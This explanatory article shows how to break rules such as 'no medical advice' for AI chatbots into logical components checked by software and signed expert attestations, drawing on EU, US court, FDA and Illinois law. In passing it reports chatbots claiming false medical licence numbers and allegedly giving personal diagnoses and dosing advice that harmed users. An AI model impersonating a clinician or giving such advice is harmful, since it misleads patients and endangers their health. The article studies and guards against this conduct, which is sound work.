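# Turning vague prohibitions on AI outputs, such as "no medical advice", into automated checks and expert attestations

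## What does a rule such as "no medical advice" forbid, and why can software not check it as written?

Laws, company policies and product instructions often forbid an AI system to produce a certain kind of content, such as medical, legal or investment advice. The people who write these bans tend to use a few ordinary words and leave somebody else to work out which sentences the words cover. For a company that runs a chatbot this is a practical problem, because the chatbot may send millions of messages a day and no staff could read them all. One response is to break the ban into smaller yes-or-no conditions, let software check some of them, and ask qualified people to vouch for the others in signed statements. Take "no medical advice", and six messages that a chatbot might send to someone with a health question:

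1. "Ibuprofen is a common treatment for headache."
2. "With your kidney disease, take paracetamol instead of ibuprofen."
3. "Your rash and fever look like measles."
4. "Chest pain spreading to your arm can be a heart attack; call an ambulance now."
5. "I am not a doctor, but two of your 500 mg tablets every six hours is fine."
6. "Your doctor has reviewed this and asks you to stop the tablet tonight."

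The ban covers all medical advice, good or bad. The kidney message is sound, since doctors steer people with kidney disease away from ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is the usual substitute. A strict ban would stop the message anyway, so a program that checks medical facts would not enforce the ban.

### Four readings of the ban

On the broadest reading, "no medical advice" forbids the chatbot from discussing health at all. A narrower reading allows general information but forbids individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation fitted to one person's circumstances. Other people think the rule forbids impersonation, so the chatbot may discuss rashes and tablets as long as it never passes for a doctor. Others care mainly about who decides. On their reading, the chatbot may inform a patient, but a clinician must take part before any message settles what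 the patient does.

| Message | No health topics | No advice fitted to a person | No posing as a doctor | No decision without a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ibuprofen | forbids | permits | permits | permits |
| 2. Kidney disease | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
| 3. Measles | forbids | forbids | permits | permits |
| 4. Ambulance | forbids | forbids, if the reader has the pain | permits | forbids |
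| 5. 500 mg tablets | forbids | forbids | permits | forbids |
| 6. Stop tonight | forbids | forbids | depends on whether a doctor reviewed it | depends on whether a doctor reviewed it |

No message gets the same verdict in every column, and several of the verdicts are arguable. The measles message is allowed in the last column because it names an illness without telling anyone to do anything, but a doctor who counts a diagnosis as a decision would disagree. The ambulance message is general first-aid information on a waiting-room poster, but a personal recommendation in a reply to a man who has just typed that his chest hurts. Taken literally, a ban on advice fitted to a person and a ban on decisions without a clinician would both keep the message from him, which is presumably not what anyone writing either ban wants.

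The tablets message opens with a disclaimer, which matters a great deal if the worry is impersonating a doctor but hardly at all if the worry is dosing. Nobody can tell from the stop-tonight message whether a doctor reviewed the case. If one did, the chatbot is passing on an instruction. Otherwise, it is claiming a doctor's authority, which is at least close to posing as one.

### Vagueness, rules and standards

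Picking one of the four readings removes an ambiguity but leaves the rule vague. A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. Suppose everyone agrees that the ban covers only advice fitted to a person. It then allows "Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys" and forbids "With your kidney disease, take paracetamol instead". "People with kidney disease usually avoid ibuprofen" and "People with kidney disease like yours usually avoid ibuprofen" are borderline cases. A reader could know everything about the patient, the drug and the conversation and still not know whether these sentences are allowed, because the ban does not define exactly where fitting begins.

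Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule. Lawmakers chose the number in advance, so a police officer needs only a radar reading to enforce it. "Drive with care" is a standard, which leaves a judge to decide afterwards whether a driver took enough care given the weather and traffic. The speed limit forbids driving at 55 on an empty road at dawn but allows 45 on black ice. A judge applying the standard can treat both cases sensibly, but neither driver gets a firm answer in advance.

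"No medical advice" works like a standard, which takes judgment to apply, although its short, absolute wording makes it look like a rule. The law behind it is no more precise. Cooley (2026), a law firm writing about chatbots and medical claims, quotes Pennsylvania's definition of medicine and surgery as the "art and science" whose objectives are curing disease and preserving health, with an exception for healing by prayer. Read literally, that covers much of what gym instructors and family members do to keep people healthy. Courts interpret such definitions case by case, but ordinary software needs a condition that is true or false for every input, and nobody has written one for "no medical advice".

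(A current language model can of course read all six messages and give a sensible opinion on each. But it has to give that opinion under some reading of the ban, and if the operator has not chosen one, the model's training or the phrasing of its instructions will choose. Better comprehension does not help with a choice that the ban's authors left open.)

### Constraints, checks and errors

A *semantic constraint* is a rule about what an output means or does for its reader, rather than which characters or fields it contains. "No medical advice" is a semantic constraint because, as the ambulance message shows, the same characters can be a poster or a personal recommendation, depending on who is reading. "No message longer than 200 characters" is not a semantic constraint, because it depends only on the characters.

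An *exact check* applies a stated rule and always gives the same answer for the same input. It might match a pattern, look something up in a database or test a digital signature. A pattern that looks for a number followed by "mg" will flag the 500 mg message every time. It will also pass the same message every time if "500 mg" is spelled out in words, so its consistency is little evidence that it detects doses correctly.

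A *learned check* uses a trained classifier or a language model, for example to check whether the measles message amounts to a diagnosis. It usually handles rewordings that no pattern covers. But it makes mistakes, and someone must measure how often before anyone can rely on it.

An *attestation* is a statement by an identified person or body that a condition holds, for which that person or body is answerable. The stop-tonight message needs one because any chatbot can generate the sentence "Your doctor has reviewed this." If a particular doctor confirms the review in a record under her own name, a patient or a court can hold her to it.

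A check can fail in two ways. A *miss* is a forbidden output that the check lets through, as when a filter allows a message that gives a dose because the message also says "I am not a doctor". A *false alarm* is a permitted output that the check blocks. Blocking the ibuprofen message because it contains a drug name is a false alarm if the company allows general health information, but correct if it bans all health topics. A filter's accuracy therefore can't be measured until someone has decided what the rule forbids.

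### Who imposes such bans, and in which sense

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, imposes a version of the ban on its customers. Under the text of its *Usage policies* (2026) effective from 20 November 2026, they may not build or offer AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also may not "state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or ...". A separate clause prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and lists medicine among those areas.

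The policy therefore contains three of the four readings. "Tailored" expresses the ban on advice fitted to a person, though the ban lifts if a suitable professional is involved. The credentials sentence is the ban on posing. The human-review clause comes close to "no decision without a clinician", but OpenAI asks there for a human without specifying a clinician. Nothing in the policy bans health as a topic. The policy also contains many standards. How much involvement is "appropriate" is unclear, and what "requires a license" depends on licensing law, which in the United States varies by state.

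The clause was broader a year or so ago. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes an earlier version, which barred any "provision of tailored advice" needing a licence and named legal and medical advice as examples. The law firm Baker Donelson told clients at the time that ChatGPT would answer medical questions as before, and that the revision was essentially an attempt to limit liability. The present clause applies to people who build or offer tools for others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about her own headache appears to fall outside it. OpenAI's ban would therefore cover a pharmacy whose app sent the kidney message with no professional involved, but it does not obviously cover ChatGPT sending the same message.

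Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users, concerns a character posing as a licensed doctor. Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a character described as a doctor of psychiatry with the user as her patient. The investigator typed that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and offered an assessment. When asked about its credentials, it claimed a degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice, a British registration and a Pennsylvania licence numbered PS306189, which is not a valid licence to practise medicine in the state.

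The Shapiro Administration, the state government behind the suit, claims that the company practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor. It wants a preliminary injunction to stop the company presenting its bots as licensed professionals. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) points out that the state relies on its existing licensing law, which lets a court intervene without proof that a patient was harmed, and that it sued the developer rather than the user who made the character. According to Cooley, Character.AI responds that disclaimers in the chat tell users that the characters are not real people, that everything they say is fiction, and that nobody should rely on them for professional advice.

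This is the easiest of the four readings for software to check, at least in part, because a program can compare a licence number with the state's register and get a definite answer. For *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026), published by the newsroom Spotlight PA, White tried the investigator's approach on five other companion and role-play services, and characters on all five supplied a false Pennsylvania licence number. White prompted for the number and, where no ready-made doctor was available, wrote a description to create one, so the test shows that these services will produce false numbers when prompted, but not how often ordinary users encounter them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) puts the same reading into statute. According to Athni's summary, it bars AI systems from using letters such as MD or RN, and bars interfaces that falsely imply a licensed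 clinician is at the other end. A stop-tonight message with no doctor behind it would arguably breach that law.

The California suits against OpenAI are mostly about claims other than unauthorised practice of medicine. In July 2026 Scott Winters of Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco, and unauthorised practice is one of his eight claims. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters uploaded medical records, including X-rays and laboratory results, and ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia (a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate) and drew up a personalised recovery plan. *AI in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, recounts that he later had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

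That claim, as the complaint frames it, is based on the diagnosis and the plan, so it relies on the ban on advice fitted to a person. The allegation would stand even if ChatGPT had opened every message with "I am not a doctor." OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026), that ChatGPT is not designed to take a clinician's place. That may well be true of the design, but Winters's complaint is about what the messages did for the man who read them, and a statement of purpose does not settle that part of a semantic constraint.

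Other plaintiffs make similar arguments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a May 2026 wrongful-death suit in San Francisco, which treats ChatGPT's dosing recommendations to a drug user as unlicensed practice. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy make the same claim about a schedule for coming off the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive. David Rosenthal, the plaintiff in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him instructions on doses and reassured him about ignoring his doctor. The courts may reject these allegations. Under the Pennsylvania suit's theory, the tablets message would be harmless because it disclaims any credentials, but under the California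 suits' theory it would be close to a central example of unlicensed practice.

Utah is an example of the fourth reading. In January 2026 the state began working with Doctronic, a company that markets an "AI doctor" but says it does not practise medicine, to automate routine prescription renewals. Athni reports that the state's medical licensing board objected that each refill requires continuing clinical judgement, and recommended suspending the programme pending review. The board was concerned that decisions would be made without a clinician, regardless of how the software was described. Only the ban on health topics has no supporter among these cases. The closest are the seven states that prohibit AI therapy chatbots, as counted in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

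### The basic idea

Someone first replaces the semantic constraint with a *decomposition*, which is a set of yes-or-no conditions called *components*, such as "the message recommends a treatment", and a formula that joins them. Software then checks the components it can handle. It uses exact checks when the answer is in a record, such as whether a licence number exists or a doctor signed, and learned checks when the answer depends on what a sentence means and the operator can measure how often the check is wrong. For the remaining questions, such as whether stopping the tablet tonight is right for this patient or whether the components together match what the ban was meant to forbid, a named expert signs an attestation and takes responsibility for it.

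## How have regulators and courts divided "advice" into separate tests?

Regulators and courts had to decide what counted as "advice" in large numbers of cases well before ChatGPT appeared. European financial supervisors and American court administrators each divided it into smaller tests that ordinary staff could apply, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did something similar for software that advises doctors. Illinois did so for AI therapy in a 2025 law. The four approaches look similar, but they differ on which feature of advice makes it dangerous.

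### Investment advice in the European Union

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II (the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive), generally requires a firm to be authorised before it gives investment advice as a business. The firm must also make sure that its recommendations suit the client. That duty doesn't apply to many other services, such as simply carrying out a client's orders, so firms have a strong interest in knowing what counts as advice. CESR, a committee of national supervisors, published a guide to the question in 2010. Its successor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), published the current version, *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II*, in 2023. The briefing is not binding, but it sets out what supervisors expect of firms.

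MiFID II defines investment advice as a "personal recommendation", and the supervisors split that phrase into five tests. A service has to meet all five before it counts as advice. Two of the tests have alternatives inside them, so the full logic is:

> a recommendation AND about a particular financial instrument AND (presented as suitable for the client OR based on the client's circumstances) AND not only for the public AND (made to an investor OR to an investor's agent)

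A recommendation must include an element of suggestion. A table of share prices contains no suggestion, but telling a client that investors with similar needs are buying a certain fund may well be one, even though it is phrased as a fact. Earlier messages can also make a later one part of a recommendation, which a program that read each message separately would miss. For example, an alert that a share has reached 40 euros is news, unless the firm previously told the client to sell at 40, in which case ESMA treats the alert as one step in a recommendation.

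Two of ESMA's worked cases show how little it takes to cross the line. In one, a website presents five funds neutrally and leaves the client to choose, which is not a recommendation. In the other, a similar site adds a button offering to find the fund that suits the client. The button leads to a few questions about goals and appetite for risk, and then the site highlights one or more funds. That site gives investment advice. (A search tool that narrows hundreds of funds down to one does not, provided that the client picks the filters.)

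The recommendation must also concern a particular instrument, such as a named share or fund. A recommendation not to buy that instrument counts too. ESMA calls a suggestion to favour bonds over shares, or Japanese investments over European ones, generic advice, which normally falls outside the definition.

The personal element is the most detailed. ESMA judges it by what a reasonable observer would think, so a firm that presents a product as right for a client is giving advice even if it knows the product is wrong for her. A firm also can't avoid giving advice by ignoring the details it collected about her income and plans, if she could reasonably expect it to have used them. If a firm tells a client that a product would suit her needs, adding "this is not advice" is unlikely to stop that from being advice.

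A tip in a newspaper or on a poster goes only to the public and so is not personal. A message on a website, app or social media is personal if it singles somebody out. The last condition is that the client acts as an investor or an investor's agent, and it is almost always obvious whether this is met. It mainly excludes companies that want advice on raising capital or mergers.

In an example from ESMA, an invented influencer called John Doe gives an answer that is only partly investment advice. He opens a live question session with a disclaimer, and a viewer called Andrea asks whether to buy more of a share that has fallen. He tells everyone who owns the share to keep it, which is not investment advice because it isn't tailored to anyone. He then tells Andrea to keep buying because she is young, has money left and can take some risk. That part meets all five tests for investment advice, despite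 the disclaimer.

Suppose an adviser writes privately to a client: "You're 30 with a steady salary and no debts, so put this year's savings into shares rather than bonds." This is not investment advice under MiFID II, although most people would call it that, because it names no particular share or fund. It meets the other tests, since it is a recommendation based on her circumstances and made to her alone, as an investor. ESMA has partly covered this gap. If shares do not suit her, the firm has probably breached a separate duty to act honestly and fairly, and if the adviser goes on to name a fund, the general remark becomes part of the advice.

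AEB, the Spanish banking association, told CESR during its consultation that "great uncertainty" remained about where advice takes place, because the five tests looked objective but still required case-by-case assessment. This objection seems right, since much of ESMA's guidance on what counts as a suggestion consists of factors that "may" or "could" matter. But the tests narrow the dispute. A firm and its supervisor can agree that a message was private and named a fund, and then argue only about whether "people like you tend to buy this product" amounts to a suggestion.

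### What court staff may tell the public

American court staff have long worked under signs forbidding them to give legal advice. In *No Legal Advice From Court Personnel* (1995), Greacen, who ran the clerk's office of the federal bankruptcy court in New Mexico, argued that "legal advice" had no inherent or even core meaning. Greacen reported that a deputy clerk who had to define the term would give no definition, or something like "advice about the law".

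Greacen illustrated the point with nine questions of the kind the public asks. One caller wants to know when an answer to a lawsuit is due. Another asks what "interrogatory" means. A third, who has a cruise booked for the date of a jury summons, asks what happens to people who don't turn up, and then what to do about the conflict. Greacen guessed, from experience and without a survey, that most deputy clerks would answer four of the nine and refuse the other five. Greacen also guessed that colleagues in the same court would disagree, and that one clerk might answer differently on different days.

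Judges had not given court staff a usable definition either. New Mexico's supreme court had expressly declined to define the practice of law, and Iowa's had quoted with approval a professional code's statement that a single definition was neither necessary nor desirable. The definitions that courts did attempt were little use to staff at the counter. Under one bankruptcy court's test, advice is legal advice if it affects important rights and requires more legal knowledge than the average citizen has. Telling someone the deadline for an appeal meets that test, yet court staff plainly should do it. Greacen worried more that a rule nobody could define let staff help the people they liked and send away the difficult ones.

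Greacen changed the reason for the rule from protecting people from bad information, the usual purpose of bans on unlicensed practice, to preventing court employees from taking sides. Bad information seemed the lesser danger, since lawyers themselves call the clerk's office to ask about procedure. Greacen therefore drafted guidelines under which staff explain procedures, terms, forms and deadlines. They do not tell a litigant whether to take a particular step, and they tell neither party anything that they would not tell the other. As a rule of thumb, they answer questions containing "Can I?" or "How do I?" and refer "Should I?" questions to a lawyer. Staff could answer all nine questions except the end of the cruise question, where the caller asks what to do.

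Greacen's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022) counts 38 states and the District of Columbia with policies or training based on the distinction between information and advice. Under typical lists, court staff may hand over a form but not suggest what to write in it, and may quote a statute but not analyse how it applies to a litigant's own facts. Some items leave staff no discretion, such as the bans on predicting who will win, recommending a particular lawyer and carrying a party's arguments to the judge. Greacen's training also includes a "website" rule, under which anything on the court's website, or on a site it links to, counts as information. This is close to an exact check because it requires searching those sites instead of judging what a statement means.

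The lists have changed over time and vary from place to place. Twenty years earlier, courts commonly barred staff from explaining what a court order meant, but staff now do it routinely. Minnesota has three lists, covering what staff must, may and may not do. Maryland lets lawyers in its court-sponsored help centres give legal advice, which Greacen found useful to the public but could not reconcile with the court's neutrality. *Giving Legal Advice Versus Providing Legal Information* (Mann and Calhoun, 2025), a training session for Arkansas court staff, describes legal advice in three ways: interpreting the law or court procedure, recommending a course of action, and applying the law to an individual. Any one of these seems to be enough in Arkansas, whereas MiFID requires all of its tests to be met. Telling a caller what "interrogatory" means might count as interpretation in Arkansas, but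 Greacen's guidelines expressly permit it.

A chatbot company could not simply adopt one of these lists, because court policies protect court staff, and in some states a private person who gave the same answers might still be practising law without a licence. Saskatchewan goes further than the American courts. According to *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, guidelines from the province's law society let even "an automated service" provide legal information, as long as it recommends no course of action and warns people to consult a lawyer. Chatbot users could also easily get around the "should" rule by asking for a recommendation without using the word, as in "What do most people in my position file?"

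### Software that helps clinicians decide

The FDA regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes certain software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version barely three weeks old, gives the agency's current interpretation, which is also non-binding. To stay outside the device rules, a software function has to meet four criteria:

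- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

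All four American criteria concern what the software is intended to do. Medical software must meet all of them to avoid being classed as a device, whereas a message must meet all of MiFID's tests to fall under the European rules on advice. Doubt about one criterion therefore favours regulating the software, but under MiFID it favours leaving the message outside the rules on advice.

The criterion on images and signals is nearly mechanical. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, and a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. (The FDA concedes that there is a continuum between the two.)

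Under the criterion on recommendations, software may inform a clinician's judgement but may not replace or direct it, so it can offer a ranked list of treatments but not a single specific instruction. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* describes a 2026 change for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now says that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The software is still legally a device, and someone with medical training has to decide whether only one option was appropriate.

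A tool can lose this leniency when its output is urgent. The leniency may apply to a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble, but it does not apply to one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is that people tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions (automation bias), especially when they have no time to check them.

Whether software counts as a medical device depends at least as much on who receives its recommendations as on what they say. The FDA says that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although under other policies it does not enforce the device rules for some of that software. A program that showed a pharmacist "With this patient's kidney disease, consider paracetamol instead of ibuprofen", with its sources, could therefore fall outside the definition, while one designed to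 send the same recommendation to the patient would meet it. Tailoring the recommendation to one patient does not by itself make the pharmacist's program a device, since decision support is meant to do that.

### AI therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) distinguishes administrative from supplementary support in therapists' use of AI. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and drafting messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping therapy notes, finding referrals and looking for trends in anonymised data. A licensed professional may use AI for both but keeps full responsibility for the output. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the professional needs the client's written consent before using AI for supplementary support.

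The line between support and therapy depends on "therapeutic communication", meaning any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural health. It includes reassurance and empathy in response to distress, as well as guidance and treatment planning. A therapist may not let AI communicate with clients in this way, make independent therapeutic decisions, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations only if the licensed professional reviews and approves them.

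A separate clause bars anyone, including companies with no therapist involved, from offering therapy to the Illinois public unless a licensed professional conducts it. This covers therapy offered through AI on the internet. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy. Makers of "wellness" chatbots will presumably try to qualify for the self-help exemption.

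Some of the boundaries are hard to apply. The Act defines administrative support as work that does "not involve communication", yet its examples include appointment reminders and drafting general messages. A client might cancel because she can't face leaving the house. If the booking software replies "I'm so sorry, that sounds hard", it has arguably offered empathy in response to distress, and if it tells her therapist that the message is a sign of depression, it has arguably detected a mental state.

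Ruder counted seven states as banning AI therapy chatbots as of 10 November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey for an app company from about two weeks earlier, lists six states, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The total depends on the criteria, and Moen counts laws aimed at such chatbots whether or not they are bans, but excludes statutes that were not readable on an official site. A California bill from Senator Steve Padilla takes a similar approach to Illinois. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* that the bill is intended to let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

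### Which tests a clerk could apply

In the table, "clerk" marks a test that someone without training in finance, law or medicine could apply by following written instructions and looking things up, and "judgement" marks one that needs a professional. None of the four bodies sorts its own tests this way, and some of the marks are debatable.

| | EU investment advice | US court staff | FDA decision support | Illinois AI therapy |
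|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the content personal? | Suitable for this client, or based on her circumstances (judgement) | Staff may not apply the law to a litigant's facts (judgement) | Patient-specific content can pass (no test) | Addresses an individual's mental health (judgement) |
| Is it a recommendation? | Suggests a course of action (judgement) on a named instrument (clerk) | Says what a litigant should do (clerk for the word "should", otherwise judgement) | Informs a clinician without directing the decision (judgement) | Therapeutic recommendations and plans need approval (judgement) |
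| Who receives it? | An investor or agent, not only the public (mostly clerk) | Either party, on equal terms (clerk) | A health professional, not a patient or caregiver (clerk) | Therapists may receive drafts; clients may not receive AI therapy (clerk) |
| Who answers for it? | An authorised firm (clerk) | The litigant, who makes the decision (no test) | The clinician, who must be able to review the basis (judgement) | A licensed professional (clerk for the licence, judgement for the review) |

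A clerk can usually determine who receives a message, and whether a firm or therapist holds a licence, by checking an address field or a register. Deciding whether something is a recommendation takes judgement in all four schemes. Three decades of court lists have not changed that, but they have settled the easy questions, so staff need to ask a supervisor or a lawyer less often.

The four also differ on personal content. Under the European rules, a recommendation must be personal to count as investment advice, because the rules protect clients from unsuitable products. The FDA's criteria accept personal content in software for clinicians because their purpose is to protect the clinician's independence. A "no medical advice" rule that copies one of these divisions therefore also inherits its purpose and gaps. MiFID's treatment of generic advice makes some sense for shares and bonds, but in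 medicine it would let a chatbot tell a patient "With your kidney disease, avoid anti-inflammatories", because the message names a class of drugs, not a particular drug.

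## How is "no medical advice" broken into components, step by step?

To avoid inheriting gaps from tests made for investors or court clerks, a company can start from the harm that it wants to prevent. Take a pharmacy whose app includes a chatbot, and whose managers have told the engineers "no medical advice". Turning those three words into a decomposition takes eight steps:

1. Write down the purpose of the ban and the harms it should prevent.
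2. Fix who is speaking to whom.
3. List the elements that make a message harmful.
4. State the exceptions.
5. Join the elements and exceptions with "and", "or" and "not".
6. Assign each component to an exact check, a learned check or an attester.
7. Decide what happens when an answer is unknown.
8. Record what no component covers.

The order matters, because nobody can sensibly decide whether "call an ambulance" deserves an exception before deciding what the ban is for.

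### Purpose, parties and elements

The pharmacy might write that the ban's purpose is to keep customers from acting on a diagnosis or treatment recommendation about their own health that no clinician has checked. It should also list what the chatbot must still be able to do, such as explain what a medicine is for, pass on a doctor's instructions and tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. Otherwise, a chatbot that refused every health question would satisfy the ban.

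This purpose combines two of the four readings of the ban, those about advice tailored to a person and decisions made without a clinician. It does not cover posing as a doctor, so the pharmacy needs a separate rule for that.

The chatbot speaks for the pharmacy, and its readers are members of the public. If they were pharmacists, the kidney message would be closer to the decision support that the FDA can leave outside its device rules. A rule limited strictly to the user's own circumstances would let the chatbot tell a mother who asks about her son's rash that he has measles. The pharmacy can define "the user's own circumstances" to include those of anyone the user is asking on behalf of, much as ESMA's tests cover an investor's agent.

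Three elements then describe a harmful message:

- **I**: it concerns the user's own circumstances.
- **D**: it states a diagnosis.
- **R**: it recommends an intervention, such as taking, changing or stopping a medicine.

Each element needs a written definition, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, ran simulated consultations in which human clinicians and Google's g-AMIE, a chatbot that takes a patient's history, had to avoid individualised medical advice. In one, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. In another, a nurse practitioner explained molar pregnancy to a patient who had received a pathology report about one, adding that it can be associated with cancer and that someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone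 level. Raters did not class either remark as definite advice. The pharmacy's definitions would have to specify whether keeping a log is an intervention, and whether explaining a pathologist's diagnosis counts as stating a diagnosis.

Rule-writers tend to find such gaps by working through examples. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, produced four rules for mental-health chatbots this way. They drafted the rules from published guidelines, then two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology marked up sample conversations and corrected the drafts. One sample showed that nobody had decided whether "self-harm" includes injury without suicidal intent. One trainee decided in writing that it does and that disordered eating does not count as self-harm. The resulting rule requires a reply to include a recognised crisis resource if the user is in crisis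 or the conversation is about self-harm, not counting disordered eating.

### Exceptions and logic

Some messages have the pharmacy's elements without doing the harm that worries it, because a doctor has approved the advice or because the user needs an ambulance. The pharmacy therefore adds two exceptions:

- **A**: a valid clinician's authorisation covers the message.
- **E**: the message falls within the emergency exception.

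With V for violation, the whole rule is:

> V = I and (D or R) and not A and not E

The rule forbids any message about the user's own circumstances that states a diagnosis or recommends an intervention, unless a clinician has authorised the message or the emergency exception applies.

The formula needs its brackets because most programming languages apply "and" before "or". Without them, a computer would evaluate it as "(I and D) or (R and not A and not E)". That version forbids "Everyone over 65 should have a flu vaccine", which is a recommendation but not a personal one. It also forbids a measles diagnosis that a doctor has approved, because the exceptions no longer apply to diagnoses.

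To evaluate V, the pharmacy needs to know the circumstances of each message as well as its words. Suppose that the ibuprofen message answers a question about what the drug is for, that the ambulance message goes to a man who has just typed that his chest hurts, and that a doctor did authorise the stop-tonight message.

| Message | I | D | R | A | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ibuprofen | no | no | no | no | no | permitted |
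| 2. Kidney disease | yes | no | yes | no | no | forbidden |
| 3. Measles | yes | yes | no | no | no | forbidden |
| 4. Ambulance | yes | no | yes | no | yes | permitted |
| 5. 500 mg tablets | yes | no | yes | no | no | forbidden |
| 6. Stop tonight | yes | no | yes | yes | no | permitted |

No component tests whether a message is medically accurate or includes a disclaimer. V therefore forbids the kidney message even though it is sound, and the words "I am not a doctor" don't affect whether V forbids the tablets message.

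Some disagreements about the components don't affect whether a message is allowed. A doctor might say that "can be a heart attack" is a diagnosis, which would change D to "yes" for the ambulance message, but the emergency exception would still permit it. A small change in the user's question, however, can change the result. If she had asked "What should I take for my headache?", the ibuprofen message would arguably be a recommendation about her own circumstances, and V would forbid it. The checks therefore need the user's question as well as the chatbot's reply.

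The exceptions need tight limits, because a "yes" for either A or E exempts a message from the rest of the rule. "Call an ambulance, and take two of your wife's heart tablets while you wait" contains an emergency instruction, so a careless definition of E would also allow the advice about the tablets. The pharmacy could apply V to each recommendation separately, or limit E to messages that contain only a listed instruction. A should likewise cover only the text the doctor approved, not anything the chatbot adds.

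Five yes-or-no components have 32 possible combinations, and V forbids only three of them, so one person can check the whole rule by hand. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules that depend on 16 facts with 393,216 valid combinations. They had a program go through every combination and used a solver (software that proves or refutes logical statements) to prove seven properties of the rules. Proofs like these can catch a missing bracket or a contradiction, but they can't show that the facts fed into the rules are true.

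### Who or what answers each question

| Component | Experts' part | Software's part |
|---|---|---|
| I, D and R | Help to write the definitions and examples | A learned check reads the conversation and the reply |
| A | A clinician judges this advice for this patient | An exact check confirms that the authorisation exists |
| E | Doctors write a list of emergencies and permitted instructions | A learned check compares the message with the list |

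A model may answer narrow questions such as I, D and R more reliably than it applies a whole rule. Lyu and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to judge whether replies broke their rules, including the crisis rule. Sixty-five of the replies already contained 988 or 911, the US crisis line and emergency numbers, but the model still flagged 55 of them as needing a crisis resource. When asked only whether each of those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, the model answered yes for 54. The team's finished system doesn't use the model for this question, because an exact text match can answer it.

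But the decomposed system raised more false crisis alarms. Of the 81 messages that the trainees judged not to need a crisis resource, it flagged 39, while the model applying the whole rule flagged 23.

A and E both combine medical judgement with software but divide the work differently. For the stop-tonight message, a clinician has to judge in each case that stopping this tablet is right for this patient. The software only checks that a signed record of her judgement exists and matches the patient and the text. It cannot check whether she read the case carefully.

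For E, doctors make their judgement in advance. They might list chest pain that spreads to the arm, signs of a stroke and severe allergic reactions, along with what the chatbot may tell people to do. A learned check then determines whether a message such as "it feels like an elephant is sitting on my chest" matches anything on that list. The pharmacy can therefore get E wrong if the doctors left something out or if the software fails to recognise something they included.

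The software must look for A in a source the chatbot cannot write to, such as the clinic's own records, and not in the message, which the chatbot writes. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper about software that runs AI agents, calls a check "self-attested" if the thing being checked controls the answer, and gives a short proof that any such check can pass something it should stop.

### When an answer is unknown

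A check will eventually fail to return an answer. If the pharmacy cannot reach the clinicians' records, A is unknown for every message, and if the emergency check times out, E is unknown. If the software searches the records and finds no authorisation, A is "no" rather than unknown. V sometimes still has a definite value when a check fails, because a single false condition in a chain of "ands" makes the whole chain false.

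| Message | Everything known | A unknown | E unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ibuprofen | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 2. Kidney disease | forbidden | unknown | unknown |
| 3. Measles | forbidden | unknown | unknown |
| 4. Ambulance | permitted | permitted | unknown |
| 5. 500 mg tablets | forbidden | unknown | unknown |
| 6. Stop tonight | permitted | unknown | permitted |

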